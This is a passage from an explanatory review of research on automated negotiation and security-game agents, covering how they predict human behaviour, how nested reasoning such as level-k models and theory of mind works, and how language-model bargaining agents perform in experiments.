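| Picks at random | 5.01 | 0.7% |
| Believes that others have her own preferences | 4.50 | 1.1% |
| Has no beliefs about the responder | 4.42 | 1.2% |
| Has correct beliefs | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| May be wrong, but all types believe the same | 4.08 | 1.7% |
| May be wrong, and each type has its own beliefs | 4.07 | 1.7% |

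Even the best version gives the actual offer a probability of less than 2 percent, but with so many possible offers this is two and a half times better than chance. Most of the improvement comes from including sensible beliefs about the responder.

Designers often assume that people expect others to be like themselves, because this assumption requires no further data. In this experiment, the version with that assumption had an extra parameter to fit for each type of proposer, but it still predicted worse than the version that left out beliefs about the responder.

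The evidence that people's beliefs were mistaken is weak. The fitted beliefs did differ from responders' real behavior. About two-thirds of responders were of one type and a third of another, while one type of proposer expected an even split and the other expected 97 percent to be of the first type. But a model that allowed mistaken beliefs lowered the error only from 4.09 to 4.07 (p = 0.07), and it did no better on some other measures of fit, such as the distance between predicted and real offers. The experiment gives much stronger support to the claim that people think about the responder than to the claim that they misjudge him.

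### Imitating people or trying to beat them

Prediction helps a principal only if it leads to better deals. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, built computer proposers from similar models and had them play against 59 new people. In the game, two proposers compete for the same responder, and neither can see the other's chips.

Some agents imitated people by making the offer that a human was most likely to make, according to the model. Others were selfish and used the model to calculate which offer would earn them the most. The table compares them with human proposers over the same 45 starting positions. The counts of accepted offers are not whole numbers because Ficici and Pfeffer averaged the outcomes when several proposers made the same offer.

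| Proposer | Offers accepted | Points for proposer | Points for responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Imitator that ignores the other players | 7.4 | 574 | 163 |
| Imitator that considers the responder | 19.8 | 1,325 | 1,418 |
| Imitator that considers responder and rival | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Best of the selfish agents | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |

The imitators improved as their models did, and the best one matched people. But the selfish agents, which were designed to maximise their own points, earned fewer than the best imitator. Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that their model of responders didn't generalise well to the new group. The selfish agents relied on this model, which wrongly predicted that people would accept greedy offers.

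An agent that searches for the most profitable offer is especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake. If its model overestimates the chance of acceptance for some offers and underestimates it for others, the overestimated ones look most profitable, so the agent tends to choose them. An imitator uses the same model but stays close to offers that people really make, which responders have had a chance to accept or refuse. Ficici and Pfeffer deliberately picked starting positions on which their agents disagreed, so the gaps in the table are probably larger than in ordinary games.

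A selfish agent can succeed when its model of responders is good enough. Gal, Grosz and colleagues (*Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, 2010) used 192 games of a two-player version of Colored Trails to learn what makes people accept an offer. Their model gave weights to the responder's own gain, the joint gain, and two kinds of inequality: who ends up with more points, and who gains more from the trade. The agent then made the offer that would earn it the most on average.

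Gal and colleagues tested the learned agent in 21 rounds with ten new people. It scored 2,880 points in total, compared with 2,440 for human proposers in the same positions. An agent that followed the Nash equilibrium, and so offered the responder as little as possible, scored 2,100. A third agent, which chose the trade with the largest product of the two sides' gains (the Nash bargaining solution), scored 2,400. The learned agent's lead over both theoretical agents was statistically significant, but its lead over people was less certain (p < 0.1).

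In one position, the proposer would have 75 points and the responder 150 without a deal. The equilibrium agent proposed a trade that would have brought them to 180 and 160. The responder refused, although the trade would have given him 10 more points. The learned agent proposed 170 each, and the responder accepted. In four other games, the learned agent asked people who were already far ahead to give up some points to help it, and all four agreed. A proposer who expects people to be selfish would never try this.

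### Favors and grudges

When people bargain with each other repeatedly, they also respond to how the other side has treated them. *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2007) studied 287 games of Colored Trails between ten people, who played each other for four to ten rounds at a time and took turns making offers. People who received a good offer in one round tended to make a good one in the next.

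Gal and Pfeffer's model gives each player a running score called merit. It starts at zero, rises when the player gives the other more than the Nash bargaining solution would, and falls when the player gives less. One term in the utility function rewards being kind to a player with positive merit and unkind to one with negative merit. Another term estimates how much an offer made now will bring the player who makes it in later rounds.

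Including either the forward-looking or the backward-looking term reduced the prediction error from 26.5 to 24.3, and including both brought no further gain. The forward-looking term seemed to matter more for predicting proposals. The model with only that term ranked the actual offer in its top quarter 51 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the model with only the backward-looking term. Weights from one-shot games gave the highest error, 27.2. An equilibrium theory designed to include fairness predicted only 42 percent of the responders' answers correctly, worse than chance. These results cover only predictions of how people treated each other, because Gal and Pfeffer did not put an agent with this model into negotiations. Ten people are also too few to say much about people in general.

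The agents in Lin and Kraus's survey had mixed results. Katz and Kraus built one for the Ultimatum Game that offers the next person more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. It also assumes that any offer above an accepted one would have been accepted, so it can learn from little data. On average, it earned more than people did. AutONA, an agent from Byde and colleagues, estimates acceptable prices from earlier negotiations. It was too timid at first and left many negotiations unfinished, but after its designers adjusted it, it performed about as well as people. QOAgent, from Lin and colleagues, had no database of past human play. It used Bayes' rule to judge which of a few types its counterpart was, and it still reached more agreements and higher scores than people did. These results suggest that a record of human behavior can help, but an agent that makes cautious assumptions can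 also do well without one.

### Three guards and eight gates

The largest tests of this approach come from allocating guards. Security agencies have too few people to watch everything, and attackers can study their routines. In a security game, the defender first decides how often to guard each target. The attacker knows these probabilities but not where the guards are on a given day, and picks one target to attack.

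An allocation designed for a perfect attacker neglects targets he would have no reason to choose, which is dangerous if real attackers sometimes choose them anyway. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested several alternatives with an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards. They saw the chance of a guard at each gate, the reward for getting through and the penalty for being caught. One gate had a guard 59 percent of the time, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so trying it was worth 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.51 points on average.

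Yang and colleagues fitted the logit rule to earlier players' choices and found a λ of 0.55, so a gate worth one point less than another attracts about 58 percent as many attackers. They calculated the best allocation of guards against such attackers and tested it on new players, at least 80 for each version of the game. In six of the seven sets of rewards and penalties, it did significantly better than the allocation designed for a perfect attacker.

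Yang and colleagues also tried prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. They assumed that attackers always pick the gate that the theory rates best, and the resulting allocations did worse than the logit ones in all seven sets. Here, allowing for unexpected choices mattered more than modelling in detail how people value risk.

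MATCH, a method that uses no model of the attacker's psychology, then outperformed the logit allocation, even after researchers had used plenty of data to estimate λ. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose from an attacker's mistake, in proportion to how much the attacker loses from it. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) asked whether modelling attackers was worthwhile at all in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*.

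They suspected that the logit rule was right about randomness but wrong about what people were trying to maximise. Many players may not work out expected values at all. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that players just add up what they see, with a weight for each item:

*u* = −9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty, as a negative number).

By this formula, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters players as much as lowering the reward by about 2.7 points. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from only 33 people. The new model fitted the choices in 51 of 100 test cases, compared with 8 for the original logit model. Much of what the older model had treated as random error was therefore a consistent pattern in people's choices, and its λ partly reflected factors the designers had left out.

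With the new formula, the modelling approach did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and significantly worse in one. Nguyen and colleagues also tested it on members and alumni of an Israeli intelligence unit. These experts played more rationally than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 rather than 0.77 in the original logit model. Even so, the allocation that allowed for imperfect attackers beat the one for perfect attackers in all 22 sets, significantly in 19. Its lead over MATCH was smaller with the experts, with six significant wins and three losses.

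MATCH improved when Nguyen and colleagues gave it their formula and used their model to tune it. The modelling approach then won significantly against it in only five sets and lost in three. Information about human habits seems to help even a method designed to avoid relying on it.

In these experiments a successful attack was worth a few cents, and real attackers may behave differently. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) explains that researchers could not run controlled trials against real adversaries while the applications dealt only with terrorism. They later ran field experiments on the Los Angeles Metro, where patrols also deal with crime and fare evasion. Fare evasion, unlike terrorism, happens often enough to provide the data.

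### Machine-learned predictors

In all of these models, a researcher decided in advance what people might care about. Neural networks can find patterns that nobody thought to include. *ElementaryNet* (2025) identifies GameNet as the most accurate predictor of how people play one-shot games with simultaneous moves, and compares it with a deliberately limited network. The limited network can only represent players who don't respond to any explicit belief about what others will do. On its own, it predicted human choices far worse than GameNet, but the difference disappeared when both networks could add players who respond to the predicted behavior of others. This agrees with the finding from Colored Trails that a model of human play has to include people's thinking about one another. Once it does, a simpler account of their other habits may be enough.

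Prediction is harder in games for which no human data exist. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that simulate people by following theories of strategic behavior, and tests them on games that are new to them. Per observation, these agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the likelihood that an AI without the theories did. They predicted best in more games than any other model, including a long hard-to-beat one that assumes people think only a few steps ahead. But the likelihood they assigned was only 1.22 times that of a forecast that gives every move the same chance. An agent that must risk its principal's money on a single choice would still be quite uncertain about what the other side will do.

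*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) studies how people adjust over many rounds of rock-paper-scissors against computer programs, some of which adapted to them. It fits models to the players' moves. The models differ in whether a player learns from past rewards, has a bias toward repeating her last move, or forecasts her opponent's next move and plays to beat it. A player who just repeats her last move is easy to exploit, while one who forecasts may notice that she is being exploited and take advantage of her opponent's strategy.

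An agent also has to turn a good forecast into a good move, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) treats forecasting and choosing a move as separate abilities. One of its tests uses records of a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. In equilibrium, everyone chooses zero. But if the people in the record averaged 30, the target is 20, and an agent that chooses zero may well lose. Earlier tests mostly had language models play each other, which can't show whether the models can predict how people play.

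### New settings and people who adapt

The main objection to learning from data is that the data come from one setting and the agent has to act in another. The studies themselves provide good evidence for this. Weights from one-shot games failed in repeated ones, and the selfish Colored Trails agents were too greedy for a new group of people. Nguyen and colleagues' method had a smaller advantage when they used their weights for 8 targets in a game with 24 targets and 9 guards. It beat MATCH significantly in 8 sets of payoffs and lost in 3. After they estimated the weights again from 388 choices in the larger game, it won in 11 and lost in 1.

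The way a game is displayed on the screen can change how people play it. Gal and colleagues gave one group of people the board game Colored Trails and another group a table listing the same possible scores. People with the table offered the responder an average gain of 36 points, compared with 47.6 for those who saw the board, and they made the equilibrium offer 57 times instead of 13. An agent trained on one display would mispredict how people behave with the other, although the choices and the money were the same. Results from laboratory tables may therefore not carry over to real purchasing.

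The usual answer is to collect new data and refit the model. Companies with thousands of similar contracts can do this. It is much harder for someone selling one bicycle, unless their agent can learn from other people's sales, and nobody can collect data on a kind of negotiation that has never taken place.

New data are also of limited use if the agent changes how people behave. Yang and colleagues waited until the end to tell players whether their attacks had succeeded, so the players couldn't learn from the guards' responses. Gal and colleagues did not tell people that some of the proposers were computers. Buyers who know they are dealing with an agent and share their experiences may act differently. For example, Katz and Kraus's agent lowers its next offer whenever somebody accepts. Each person meets it only once and has no personal reason to refuse a low offer, but a group that understood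 the rule could earn more if they all refused.

Suppose an agent has learned that 88 percent of students with a limit of $75 accept a price of $65 when a refusal ends the talks. It then starts offering $55 to anyone who refuses. Once students hear about this, they compare a gain of $10 now with a gain of $20 from the next offer. With the same λ of 0.2 as before, only about 12 percent of them accept the first price. Their preferences and their tendency to make errors are unchanged, but the old acceptance rate no longer predicts what they do. An agent that had estimated the preferences separately could have predicted the drop, provided it also had an accurate estimate of what the students expected it to offer next.

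## Reasoning about how the other side reasons

Once students hear that refusing an offer brings a lower price, they wait for the lower price. An agent can learn this from new records, or predict it by reasoning about what buyers infer from its prices. Researchers who prefer prediction build nested models, in which the agent's model of the buyer includes the buyer's model of the agent.

The case for nesting is that every offer also carries information. Suppose sellers of such bicycles open at either $70 or $64. The student knows that 70 percent of sellers in a hurry open at $64, compared with 10 percent of the others. He also knows that sellers in a hurry cut their price to $50 on the last day, while the others never change theirs. He would pay up to $90. At first he thinks the woman is as likely to be in a hurry as not, and that there is a one-in-four chance somebody else will buy the bicycle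 if he waits.

If the agent asks $70, the chance that she is in a hurry is 25 percent by Bayes' rule. Buying now gains the student $20, while waiting gains him 0.75 × (0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20) = $18.75 on average, so he buys. If the agent asks $64, the chance that she is in a hurry rises to 87.5 percent. Buying now gains him $26, but waiting gains him $28.69 on average, so he waits. The lower price therefore loses the immediate sale, although an agent given only the student's limit would have rated it the safer choice.

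A perfect Bayesian equilibrium also includes such inferences, but it requires both sides to carry them through completely. The models in this section let each side stop after a few steps of reasoning, and the agent has to estimate how many steps the other side takes.

### Fifty, thirty-three, twenty-two

The usual example of these steps is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, trying to guess two-thirds of the average. In level-k models, a level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. If such players pick at random, their guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22. Levels 3 and 4 guess 15 and 10, and the guesses at higher levels approach the equilibrium of zero. These figures are for a large group, where one person's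 guess hardly moves the average.

Thinking further ahead than this helps only if the others do so too. In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, which makes the target 24.5. A guess of 22 misses the target by less than 3, while 33 and 15 both miss by about 9 and zero misses by 24.5. A player in such a group does best by taking about two steps, and each further step makes her guess worse.

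With only two players, choosing well doesn't require predicting the other person's choice. The lower number is always closer to the target, so zero at least ties whatever the other person does. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play two such games, and only six chose zero in both. The others had missed something about the game itself, which a better model of their opponent would not have fixed. An agent that observes a poor move can easily confuse a misunderstanding of the game with a poor model of the opponent.

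Level-k models are odd in that each player thinks everyone else is exactly one level below her. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong introduced in 2004, she expects a mixture of all the lower levels. In a game where players pick numbers from 0 to 100 and try to guess two-thirds of the average, a level-2 player in a level-k model guesses about 22. If she instead thinks that 40 percent of the others guess at random and 60 percent are at level 1, she expects an average of 40 and guesses about 27.

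Camerer and colleagues estimated that people take 1.5 steps on average in a range of one-off games, while Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate is closer to 0.5. Both teams found few people at the higher levels. These estimates depend on where the counting starts. A guess of 30 is a little more than one step down from 50 but three steps down from 100, the highest number allowed.

### What he wants, and what he thinks she wants

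Guessing games leave out the fact that people want different things, which is important in bargaining. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's goals and beliefs theory of mind, and they describe its depth in orders. Suppose the student turns down $70 and asks if he can have the bicycle on Saturday.

An agent with zero-order theory of mind only tracks which offers people accept. It judges $70 less likely to succeed and may try $66. A first-order agent infers from what the student said that he needs the bicycle for the weekend, so it offers Saturday at $70. A second-order agent also considers that the student is drawing conclusions about the seller. If it agrees to Saturday at once, he will see that the day is no inconvenience to her, and he may refuse to pay for it.

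In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) studied software agents of this kind in Colored Trails, the game of chips and colored squares. They had already used similar agents in a two-player version, where players alternate offers and each knows only their own goal square. That version shows most clearly how the agents interpret an offer.

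Suppose the counterpart offers a gray chip for a black one. A first-order agent calculates what the trade would be worth to him for each square that could be his goal, and rules out any square for which he would not gain. If his goal were the bottom right corner, he would gain 600 points, so that square is a strong candidate. If it were the bottom left corner, he would gain only 50, and he could have gained 150 by offering a white chip instead, so the agent considers that corner unlikely.

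A second-order agent makes the same calculation about itself. In one example, it can make an offer that lets the counterpart rule out five possible goals or one that rules out only two. The more revealing offer helps the counterpart propose trades that suit both sides. The agent can also make a misleading offer if it expects to earn more that way.

Since the agent doesn't know how deeply its counterpart reasons, it keeps a confidence between 0 and 1 in each order of theory of mind. After every offer from the other side, it updates this confidence:

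new confidence = (1 − *s*) × old confidence + *s* × (value of the offer made / value of the best possible offer).

Here *s* is the agent's learning speed, and the values are what the offers would be worth to the kind of reasoner the agent has in mind. With a learning speed of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.6, an offer worth 90 percent of the best one raises the confidence to 0.63, while an offer worth 20 percent lowers it to 0.56. A first-order agent with a confidence of 0.63 gives 63 percent of the weight to its first-order forecast and 37 percent to its zero-order forecast. An agent capable of deep reasoning can thus learn to play more simply against a simple counterpart.

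### How much each order gained

The 2022 simulations used a three-player game much like Ficici and Pfeffer's, in which two rivals each offer a trade to the same responder. But in the 2022 version everyone could see the board, the chips and the goals, so the rivals were uncertain only about each other's reasoning. In each run they played 1,000 practice games and then one that counted, and de Weerd and colleagues averaged the results of 5,000 runs.

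When the board, chips and goals were always the same, theory of mind helped little. Against a zero-order rival, a zero-order agent gained about 15 points per game and a first-order agent gained 16.8. Higher orders added nothing more against that rival. Against rivals who used theory of mind, the second and third orders each added a further gain, but the fourth never did.

When every game had a new board, new chips and new goals, a first-order agent gained 22 points against a zero-order rival, which gained nothing. De Weerd and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is most useful in unpredictable surroundings. However, the zero-order agent was badly handicapped because it kept a separate record for every board. On a new board, it relied on its initial belief that the responder would accept anything, so it asked for all the responder's chips.

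In the earlier two-player simulations, zero-order agents grouped offers by how many chips each side would give, which let them learn from one board to the next. With suitable learning speeds, two such agents together gained more than 400 points on average, more than any pair of second-order agents. An agent that generalises sensibly from its records can do well without reasoning about anyone's goals.

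Some of the benefit of deeper reasoning also went to other players. In the three-player game with a fixed board, two zero-order rivals gained 15 points each and the responder gained 21.4. With two second-order rivals, the total gain was higher, but each rival gained only 14.4 and the responder gained 28.1. Each rival foresaw that the other would make the responder a good offer, so it had to improve its own.

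First-order theory of mind was even less rewarding with two players. If two zero-order agents both stuck to their first offer, the negotiation failed. A first-order agent avoided this by finding a trade the other side wanted, but its zero-order partner then got the larger share, and did best by never changing its offer. Second-order agents did better. They usually got the larger share against first-order agents and divided the gains about evenly with each other. Each agent assumed, usually wrongly, that its counterpart learned at the same speed as itself, so nesting can help even when the nested model is inaccurate.

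The researchers also had 27 students play 24 two-player games against these agents. The students scored 60 points more than zero-order agents, 50 points less than first-order agents and about the same as second-order agents. Although nobody told the students that the agents differed, their offers looked more like second-order reasoning when they faced a second-order agent, and those games came closest to Pareto-efficient outcomes. How deeply people reason seems to depend partly on whom they are dealing with, so an agent can't treat its counterpart's depth of reasoning as fixed.

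### Beliefs about beliefs, and what they cost

The most general framework for nested reasoning is the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set out in 2005. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that acts repeatedly in a world it can't fully observe. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the best expected result over the whole period. For a bicycle seller, the state might include the buyer's limit and whether the shop round the corner has closed.

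An interactive POMDP adds a model of the other party to the state. This model contains their goals, observations and beliefs, and those beliefs can include a model of the agent. Before each offer, the agent predicts how the other party will interpret it, how it will change their plans, and what they will do next. The agent can therefore work out when learning more is worth giving something up now, for example by asking a high price to see how the other party responds.

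In principle the nesting never ends, because the buyer's model of the agent contains a model of the buyer, and so on. Designers stop it at a chosen depth by assuming that the party there doesn't model anyone. Even then it takes a lot of computation. If the agent considers 20 prices and predicts the buyer's reply to each by working out how the buyer would evaluate 20 counteroffers, it has 400 cases to evaluate. If the buyer in turn predicts the agent's reply to each counteroffer, there are 8,000, and another level makes 160,000. The agent has to repeat this for every type of buyer it considers possible and for every further round it plans ahead.

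The problem is larger still, because a belief is a set of probabilities. A buyer may think the seller is in a hurry with a probability of 25 percent, 26 percent or any figure in between, so the agent can't list all the buyer's possible beliefs and has to work with a sample or a few typical ones. Each simplification may introduce an error, which carries over to every level above. People seldom reason more than two steps, so an agent negotiating with them may lose little by stopping at the second or third order.

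### Do machines have a depth?

That advice relies on measurements of people. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that these measurements do not carry over to language models. In his view, a model's depth of reasoning is limited by its computing budget and the length of text it can handle rather than by human attention and memory. For famous games, a model may not need to reason at all, because it can recall the solution from textbooks in its training data.

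The paper presents no new experiment, and the earlier studies it collects fit only partly. One found that models play closer to equilibrium than people do in the guessing game. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. In that game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, and betrayal always earns a player more, so recall of the textbook solution can't explain GPT-3.5's higher rate of cooperation.

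To separate reasoning from recall, researchers need games that are not in the textbooks and in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In many games, different depths lead to the same move. Suppose two sides each claim some of ten chips and get nothing if the claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player claims six. An observer who sees a claim of six can't tell whether the player reasoned two steps ahead or not at all.

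*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) introduces four games that avoid this problem. In the most unusual one, five players sit in a ring and each picks a number up to 20. A player receives her number in points, 10 more if it is exactly 3 below her left neighbor's, and 3 more if it is exactly 7 above her right neighbor's. Players at levels 0 to 9 pick 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, respectively. The numbers don't fall steadily, so a model can't succeed by subtracting the same amount at each level.

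Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents from level 0 to level 9. They gave each model either a written description of the opponent's level or only 30 of the opponent's past moves, which contained some random error. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right move, from the worst model to the best. The results for past moves come from the condition with the least error.

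| Game | Opponent's level described | Level inferred from 30 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a number from 50 to 70, with a bonus for being slightly below the other player | 49.0–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring of five players | 41.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |
| Auction in which the loser also pays | 54.0–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Claims on a shared sum | 49.0–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |

When given the opponent's level, these models could reason much further ahead than people usually do. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game because above level 4 it tended to stop one level short, though the steps it took were almost always correct. Every model was within one level of the correct answer more than 80 percent of the time in every game.

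Inferring an opponent's level of reasoning was much harder, and the models did worst in the game most like bargaining, where two players make claims on a shared sum. They also overestimated simple opponents. One step of reasoning is enough against a level-0 player, but the models often took several more, even when they had correctly predicted that player's move.

Each model was more accurate in trials where its written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about its choice. DeepSeek v4 Pro's accuracy was 21.4 percent with such a remark and 10.4 percent without. The remark may help, or models may just make it more often in easier trials. The comparison between models doesn't support the first explanation, because Sonnet 4.6 made such remarks in only 6 percent of trials and DeepSeek in 66 percent, yet Sonnet's overall accuracy works out slightly higher, at about 21 percent compared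 with 18.

### The same level in every round

A negotiating agent also has to update its estimate of how the other side reasons as the talks go on. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested this with six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot gives every player 0.4 tokens, so the group gains from each token contributed but the contributor loses 0.6.

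People in an earlier experiment started by contributing about half their tokens, then reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round over ten rounds as they saw others contribute less. The models' average contribution instead rose slightly at every model size. When asked directly, the 32-billion-parameter model responded to others much as people did, giving about half a token more for each additional token it was told they had contributed. But it didn't adjust this way from one round to the next, and it almost always contributed its usual amount even when told that a round was the last.

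Teo concludes that a model recalls a level of reasoning for a type of game and keeps to it. Teo has good evidence that these models don't adapt, but the claim about levels is weaker. In the contribution game, contributing nothing earns a player the most in any single round whatever the others do, so every level from 1 upward would choose it. By Zhang and Sarkar's standard, the game therefore can't measure depth of reasoning, and steady contributions may only reflect training that makes models cooperative. In the guessing game, the 32-billion model chose 44.4 almost every time. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the highest possible guess rather than from 50.

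Teo notes that in another study, larger, more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round. The Qwen 2.5 results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models, but many companies run small models because they are cheap, so an agent may well encounter one.

### Two predictable opponents

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* compares six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) with people from earlier experiments, using the same games and nearly the same instructions. People and models did not play each other. In one rock-paper-scissors test, each group played against two simple programs that followed a fixed habit 80 percent of the time after a win or a loss.

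One program repeats its move after winning, and after losing switches to the move that beats its last one. Against it, models won 4.5 more games than they lost on average, and people won 2 more than they lost. The other program repeats its move after losing, and after winning switches to the move that its last one beats. Against this one, people won 6.4 more games than they lost, but models lost 6.4 more than they won.

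The models' habit explains both results. After losing with rock, most of them tended to play scissors next. The program that repeats its winning move plays paper again, so scissors beats it. The other program switches from paper to rock, which beats scissors. The models succeeded against the first program because their habit happened to suit it, not because they had worked it out. People, by contrast, changed their play to fit the opponent. Against the program that repeats its losing moves, they became over 20 percentage points more likely to repeat a winning one.

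DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did worst against that program, with 20 more losses than wins. Claude 3.7 came out just ahead. R1 played the textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma, almost never cooperating, but it lacked the separate skill of noticing an opponent's habit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, wording could also matter more to models than incentives. The models cooperated 16 percent of the time when told that there was only one round, but 33 percent of the time when told that the game would continue with a probability of zero, which means the same thing. For people, the figures were 10 and 9 percent. The models also differed widely from one another. Under the second wording, Claude 3.5 cooperated every time and R1 never did. An agent can therefore predict very little about a counterpart's behavior from knowing only that it is a language model.

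### What people expect of a machine

People's ideas about how machines think affect how they play against them. After playing each other, the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study played the guessing game against ChatGPT and Claude, in groups of one student and two models. The students knew who their opponents were but not what those opponents had chosen. Their guesses averaged 23, compared with 29 against two other students. The share who chose zero rose from 4 to 15 percent.

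Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six explained that a model could reason its way to the equilibrium, and four expected the models to cooperate so that all three could share the prize. Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had chosen 50, so the students had greatly overestimated them.

Their mistake did not make them lose, because the group was small. If two players choose 50 and the third chooses zero, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. Any guess below 50 by the third player would have won. Against eight models that chose 50, a student who chose zero would have lost, because the target would have been 29.6, which is closer to 50.

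All the students played against people before they played against models, so practice may have lowered their later guesses. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people was the first game played. Without that session, the difference in the average shrinks from 6 points to about 4 and could be due to chance. The increase in zeros remains, but the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.066). The experiment dates from 2024, and people who have used newer models may expect something different from them.

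If people bargain differently with an AI agent than with each other, the agent can't rely only on records of bargaining between people. A buyer who thinks the agent is always calculating may look for a trap in a generous offer, while one who expects it to cooperate may ask for more. The agent has to estimate how the buyer thinks it reasons, even if the buyer is wrong.

### Finding out who is on the other side

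An agent that can reason to any depth still has to decide how deeply to reason about a given counterpart. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's games, a player who misjudges this earns fewer points. Each player picks a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points, plus a bonus of 24 for being exactly 2 below the other player, or 8 for being exactly 1 below. A level-0 player picks 70 and a level-1 player picks 68.

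Against a level-0 player, the best choice is 68, which earns 92 points. An agent that mistakes this opponent for level 1 picks 66 and earns only 66 points, less than the 70 it would have earned by not thinking about the opponent at all. Underestimating the opponent loses a similar number of points. Against a level-1 player, 66 earns 90 points, while an agent that mistakes this opponent for level 0 picks 68 and earns 68.

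The agent can look for evidence of the counterpart's level in its moves, as de Weerd and colleagues' agents do when they adjust their confidence in each order. But that takes several rounds, and the language models in Zhang and Sarkar's tests often failed even with 30 past moves. If an agent thinks levels 0 and 1 are equally likely and has only one move, its best choice is 68, which earns an average of 80 points. If it knew the counterpart's level in advance, it would average 91.

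## Leaving the modelling to a general language model

Agents that calculate an equilibrium, fit a model to past records or count levels of reasoning need a designer to decide in advance what to estimate. They also need offers in a form they can process. Suppose the student writes that he could pay $60 tonight, but that his brother thinks the brakes look worn. A program built to exchange prices registers the $60 but misses the date, the objection and the hint that somebody is advising him.

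A large language model can read the whole message and answer it. Developers who build agents on such models often add no separate model of the other party. Their agents bargain in ordinary words, so the two sides don't have to install the same software or agree on a protocol first. With different instructions, the same model can sell a bicycle or renew a cleaning contract. When a provider releases a better model, the agent should improve without a redesign. The developers are mainly betting that a model trained on huge amounts of text has already learned a good deal about how people bargain.

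### From instructions to an offer

A language-model agent is an ordinary program that calls a language model. Before each move, the program assembles a prompt that begins with the mandate, which here is to sell the bicycle by Sunday for as much as possible and not to give out the woman's address. It then lists facts that the buyer must not see, such as her reservation value of $40. It adds the whole conversation so far, because the model keeps no memory between calls, and ends with instructions about the form of the answer.

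The model continues this text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything before it. It might first reason in writing that the student may be in a hurry, since he wants the bicycle tonight, and that new brake pads would cost about $10. It then writes a message that offers the bicycle with new pads for $68, and enters 68 in a separate field. The program checks that 68 is above the woman's limit, removes the reasoning and sends the rest. When the student replies, the program adds his reply to the text and calls the model again.

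Reasoning can influence an offer only if the model produces the reasoning first. In Liang and Xu's experiment with supply contracts, the answer form listed the decision and the public message before the private reasoning. This order makes little difference to models that reason at length before answering. But a model that fills in the form from top to bottom without reasoning first accepts or refuses a contract before it writes down any calculation.

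### Looking for the counterpart model

Liang and Xu's form also had a field where the seller's agent described its belief about the buyer. Such a field can hold a counterpart model. The principal can also write one into the mandate, for example by stating that students rarely pay more than $75. Or a separate program can calculate something about the other side and add it to the text. Without any of these, the agent's assumptions about buyers are spread over billions of numbers inside the language model, where nobody can read them directly.

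Even a very simple addition can help. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had the model Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives who could adopt a plan only if all three voted for it. The representative who chose the plan to vote on could see everyone's points and was reminded that it needed three votes. Yet it often proposed a plan that reduced another group's points, and that group's representative vetoed it. When the program also displayed how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of agreements rose from 6 to 31 in 60 games. That result is still unimpressive, because a proposer choosing at random would have picked a plan that benefits everyone half the time.

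When a language model is asked what its counterpart wants, its answer may have little to do with its offers, so asking may be a poor way to inspect its counterpart model. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) used records of people dividing food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person had a private order of priority for the three items, so there were six possible orders. Cui and Lin asked a model with 70 billion parameters for the other person's order five times per turn, and treated the shares of its answers as probabilities. These were less accurate on average than giving all six orders the same probability. Only 31 percent of the model's clear offers were the best offer for the order it had named most often.

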